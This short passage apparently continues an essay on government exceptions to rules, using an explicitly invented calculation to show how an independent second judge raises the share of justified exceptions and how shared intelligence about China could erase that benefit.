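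The invented calculation about bias shows how much an outside judge could help. When the government decided alone, about 8% of its exceptions were justified. Suppose it also needs the agreement of a second, equally fallible judge whose mistakes are independent of its own. Out of 10,000 situations, both would approve 81 justified exceptions and 99 unjustified ones, so 45% would be justified. The exceptions would then break even if a justified one did about 1.2 times as much good as an unjustified one did harm, instead of 11 times. But if the second judge relies on the same intelligence briefing about China, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share of justified exceptions could stay close to 8%.
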